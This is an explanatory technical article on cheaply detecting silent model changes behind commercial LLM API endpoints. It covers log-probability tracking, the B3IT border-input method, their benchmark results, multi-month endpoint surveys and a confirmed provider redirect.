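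Most endpoints don't return log-probabilities. In 2025, Chauvin and colleagues tried all 813 endpoints on OpenRouter. 710 answered, and 164 of those (23%) returned log-probabilities. These included every available xAI model, several OpenAI models such as the GPT-4.1 series, and many open-weight models. Fireworks and Azure gave log-probabilities for five tokens, xAI for eight and the others for 20. Access can also disappear without warning. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

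### The TinyChange benchmark

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of an open-weight model. Some copies are fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one ordinary chatbot conversation per step. Others are missing some of their weights or have random noise added to them. They applied TinyChange to five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, producing 290 copies. Each test compared ten outputs per prompt from the original with ten from a copy. For log-probability tracking, they mixed the test prompts with other requests to reproduce the noise of a busy server.

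They compared their method with Model Equality Testing, which compares the tokens of whole answers, and with a small test based on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. Costs are for hourly sampling at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | Average AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| MMLU, 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
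| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The $0.14 pays for only one request an hour, so ten new readings take ten hours to collect. Ten readings an hour would still cost only about $1.40 a year. Cost has ended monitoring projects before. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, which ran a standard benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

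The evidence on accuracy is less clear, because the intervals for log-probability tracking and the MMLU test overlap heavily. The MMLU test is the benchmark's closest equivalent to a symbolised comparison. It labels each answer right or wrong and averages the absolute change in each question's accuracy. With two labels, that change equals the total variation distance. A simple labelled test on fixed prompts therefore did nearly as well overall as log-probability tracking, but cost more than 2,000 times as much.

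Log-probability tracking led more clearly on the smallest changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when about 0.1% of a model's weights were missing, while the MMLU test needed about 6% of them to be missing and Model Equality Testing needed half. It could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all the weights. In one small Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as one ordinary step did, which explains the difficulty.

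The choice of prompt hardly mattered. Among 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, the longest had an AUC only about 1% higher than the shortest. Fine-tuning, pruning and noise tend to affect the whole model, so almost any prompt can reveal them. TinyChange doesn't include quantisation, new system prompts or faulty routing, so its scores don't show how well the methods detect those.

### A survey of 189 endpoints

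Chauvin and colleagues then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour over more than four months in 2025. They tracked some endpoints for less time than others, for a total of 42.8 endpoint-years. They replaced the permutation test with thresholds on S, which they computed between adjacent windows of 24 readings. They flagged a change if S was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above 1.0.

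This rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 were on free versions of endpoints whose paid versions showed the same change. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 a year, followed by Lambda at 1.9. Nebius had 0.9, Chutes had 0.8, and xAI had 0.4. The survey found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints in 6.9 endpoint-years.

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Most of the endpoints served such models, but that doesn't fully explain the imbalance. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure are counted as serving closed models and everyone else as serving open ones, the open-weight endpoints changed about four times as often per year.

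No one has confirmed these changes. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. False alarms are unlikely to account for many of the 37, because the rule was so strict. An S of 1.0 means the probability of a typical listed token rose or fell by a factor of about 2.7. Such a strict rule would also have missed most of the subtle changes that the method detected on TinyChange, so 0.86 a year is probably an underestimate.

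### Why near-ties reveal small changes

Chauvin and colleagues (2026) developed Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT) for the many endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely first token.

Suppose two tokens have equal scores and an update raises one score by 0.01. By the temperature formula, that token's new probability is 1/(1 + exp(−0.01/T)). The table shows the effect at four temperatures and the number of answers needed on each side of the update for an 80% chance of detecting the change at a 5% false-alarm rate.

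| Temperature | New split | JSD (nats) | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.25% / 49.75% | 0.000003 | 630,000 |
| 0.1 | 52.5% / 47.5% | 0.0003 | 6,300 |
| 0.01 | 73.1% / 26.9% | 0.029 | 70 |
| 0.001 | over 99.99% / under 0.01% | 0.216 | about 9 |

The same low temperature makes an ordinary prompt useless for detecting small changes. If the top token's logit leads the runner-up's by 0.1 at a temperature of 0.01, that token comes up 99.995% of the time. An update that cuts the lead to 0.09 lowers the rate to 99.988%, so almost every answer stays the same.

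For two tokens with probabilities p and 1 − p, the information in one answer about a small change is

p(1 − p)(Δ/T)²

where Δ is the change in the gap between their scores. At a tie, p(1 − p) stays at ¼ while 1/T² grows without limit as the temperature falls. If either token leads, p(1 − p) shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows, so the information goes to zero. Chauvin and colleagues prove the general version, which covers any number of tied tokens and almost any direction of change in the weights.

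In the extreme case, an even split between two tokens collapses to a single token. The average of (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 0) is (0.75, 0.25), which has an entropy of 0.811 bits. The two distributions have entropies of 1 and 0 bits, which average 0.5, so the JSD is 0.811 − 0.5, or 0.31 bits (0.216 nats). This is nearly 15 times the value in the example where refusals tripled. The total variation is 0.5.

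### Finding border inputs

Exact ties are common in practice, though they should be very rare given the huge range of possible scores. Chauvin and colleagues attribute them to rounding and to server noise, which can tip a near-tie either way even at temperature zero.

Other work supports this explanation. *MarginGate* (2026) ran the same prompts through five open-weight models in batches of different sizes. Between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens changed, not counting changes caused by earlier ones. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the replacement token was almost always among the model's top few candidates, so a small gap between the top two is a good warning that a token may change.

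To find border inputs, B3IT sends thousands of one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero and keeps those that produce more than one first token. A prompt that splits evenly between two first tokens passes this check 75% of the time. B3IT then sends each remaining prompt 50 more times to record how often each first token normally appears.

The search for border inputs has to be repeated for each endpoint. Being a border input on one endpoint barely raised a prompt's odds of being one on an endpoint with a different model (odds ratio 1.07). Even between providers of the same model, the odds ratio was only 2.4. One search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's endpoint, but none on Amazon's after almost 15,000 requests.

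B3IT at temperature zero depends on noise that other tests have to filter out. If a provider made its servers fully deterministic, every prompt would give the same first token each time, and the search would find nothing. The monitor would then have to use a temperature slightly above zero. It would have to stay at that temperature, because many endpoints behave differently at exactly zero than just above it. Chauvin calls this difference a mystery and suspects that providers apply special rules at zero.

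### The test and its benchmark results

In its simplest form, B3IT raises an alarm if any token appears in the old answers to a prompt but not in the new ones, or the reverse. This rule causes false alarms when there are too few new answers. If a prompt's answers split evenly between two tokens, three new answers will all be the same token 25% of the time. With five such prompts, this happens for at least one prompt 76% of the time, so an unchanged endpoint would usually trigger an alarm. Eight new answers per prompt would bring the false-alarm rate below 5%.

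In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead computed the total variation between old and new answers for each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. This works much better with few answers. Under the same assumptions, a prompt's total variation is 0.5 if its three new answers match and 0.17 if they don't. The average reaches 0.5 only if all five sets match, which happens by chance about once in 1,000 checks but happens in every check if every prompt has collapsed to one token.

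They tested B3IT on a larger version of TinyChange, with nine models and even smaller changes. With five prompts and three answers per prompt, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.90, and hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year. At the same cost, Model Equality Testing scored 0.61, even with its temperature set to zero, and it would cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. B3IT also scored 0.87 on copies fine-tuned for only one step. Log-probability tracking remained slightly better, but B3IT works on endpoints that return only text.

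Spreading 50 requests evenly over five prompts worked better than using one prompt for all 50, probably because an update can leave any one near-tie unchanged.

### The prompt or the distance measure

B3IT closely resembles the JSD pipeline because both compare symbol frequencies in two windows. Its sensitivity comes almost entirely from the prompts and the low temperature, not from total variation.

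On a border input that splits evenly between two tokens, total variation, JSD and the Hamming distance all depend only on how far the new split is from 50/50, so they rank every possible result in the same order. With three answers per prompt, this also holds for their averages over five prompts, because each average depends only on how many prompts have three matching answers. Once each measure has its own calibrated threshold, all three raise the same alarms. They can disagree if the splits are uneven or a new token appears, but a company that used JSD in B3IT would probably notice little difference.

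Changing the prompt makes a much bigger difference. In the temperature table, the measure and the update stay the same, yet the number of answers needed falls from 630,000 to about nine. The benchmark is consistent with this, since Model Equality Testing did poorly at temperature zero with prompts not chosen for near-ties. That comparison isn't perfect, because the test also uses more tokens and a different measure. Nobody seems to have run total variation on ordinary prompts and JSD on border inputs in the same experiment.

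Well-chosen prompts also help tell different models apart. With only ten answers to each of five short-list questions, the standard chi-squared test that Miao and colleagues used was correct 97.8% of the time for a DeepSeek model and 91.5% for GLM-5.3. A company that wants a more sensitive monitor should therefore look for better prompts before it compares divergence measures.

### B3IT on live endpoints

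Chauvin and colleagues looked for border inputs on 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers. They tried up to 2,000 prompts per endpoint and found at least one border input on 76% of the endpoints. They chose mainly the cheapest endpoints and dropped any that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so the result may not apply to the most expensive models.

Reasoning models are harder to monitor because they write out their reasoning before the answer. The researchers turned reasoning off where they could. Otherwise they used the first token of the reasoning, which meant paying for up to 2,048 extra tokens per request. This raised the share of endpoints with a border input only to 78%. Amazon's endpoints for OpenAI's two gpt-oss models hid the reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see its first token. The same problem arises with any model whose provider hides the reasoning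 and doesn't let users turn it off. The first visible token of the answer is a poor substitute because it depends on everything the model wrote before it.

In a separate run, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days, collecting three new answers per prompt each day. They counted a change only if the average total variation stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition, which is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. The log-probability survey found 0.86, but it used different endpoints and rules.

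The four-day condition filters out chance results but also excludes short faults, and it would have excluded the Grok update that was live for 16 hours. The cut-off of 0.5 is strict too and may have missed some real changes. For example, if a prompt's responses normally split 54/46 between two tokens and then collapse to the more common one, the total variation is only 0.46.

### The Together AI redirect

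Together AI has publicly confirmed one of the eight changes. B3IT flagged Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 on Together AI, and the company's *Changelog* (2026) shows that it redirected that model to the larger Ministral model on January 29. The entry describes its redirects as "same-lineage upgrades with compatible behavior". An entry from January 23 lists a redirect from DeepSeek-V3-0324 to DeepSeek-V3.1. B3IT also detected changes in DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that those providers may have made a similar swap.

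The redirect is good evidence that B3IT works on a live endpoint, but it was an easy test because almost any method would have detected a switch to a model twice the size. The other seven changes have no direct confirmation, so the run doesn't show how often B3IT detects subtle updates outside the laboratory.

The case also shows how much a provider can change under its own rules. Together AI's *Deprecations* page allows a redirect after three days' notice if the new model is an upgrade in the same line. It rules out redirects to models with a different architecture or a large shift in behaviour, because "a silent redirect would be misleading". It doesn't mention model size. To keep the old model, users had to pay for a dedicated endpoint. On February 25, less than four weeks after the redirect began, Together AI withdrew the replacement from its shared service as well.

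### The cost of high sensitivity

A test that detects one step of fine-tuning will also detect changes that no customer would notice. In one of the 37 changes in the log-probability survey, the text of the listed tokens on a Chutes endpoint changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues think this was a superficial change to the tokeniser. New hardware or a new compiler can also trigger such a test. On border inputs, even a lasting change in server load could shift the split, since server noise helps decide each near-tie.

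The size of an alarm is little help in judging how important the change is. A tiny change in two scores can move a border input from an even split between two tokens to a single token, and replacing the whole model can't shift the output distribution much more than that. Chauvin and colleagues want providers to disclose even small changes, but a company that only wants to know whether its product still works needs a different test.

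Some audits are deliberately less sensitive. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes IRIS, an audit designed to ignore temperature changes but detect when the model behind an endpoint is replaced. *KBF* (2026), which checks whether resellers supply the model they advertise, leaves B3IT and log-probability tracking out of its experiments because they compare an endpoint only with its own past, so they would miss a reseller that had supplied the wrong model from the first day.

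Tests that are highly sensitive to weight changes can still miss other changes. Log-probabilities describe the model's output before the software draws a token, so a fault in the drawing step could leave them unchanged. If a provider shortened answers by making the model more likely to stop, the first token might not change. B3IT sets the temperature itself, so it wouldn't detect a change to the default temperature that other users get.

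B3IT is especially weak at detecting partial rollouts. If 16% of requests reach a changed model that always picks one of the two tied tokens, the split moves from 50/50 to 58/42. With five prompts and three answers to each, the probability that the average total variation reaches 0.5 rises only from 0.10% to 0.14%. Detecting this shift on a single border input would take about 600 answers before the rollout and 600 after.

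The most serious gap is that these prompts, like any fixed list, can miss a change that affects only one kind of request. A prompt such as "x" would not trigger a safety filter for medical questions, a switch to a cheaper model for long coding tasks, or a backdoor that responds to a particular phrase.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap tests often and investigating more fully after each alarm. This is sensible for changes to the weights or the servers. But a company that tests realistic prompts only after an alarm would never investigate the medical filter, so it should also run those prompts on a regular schedule.
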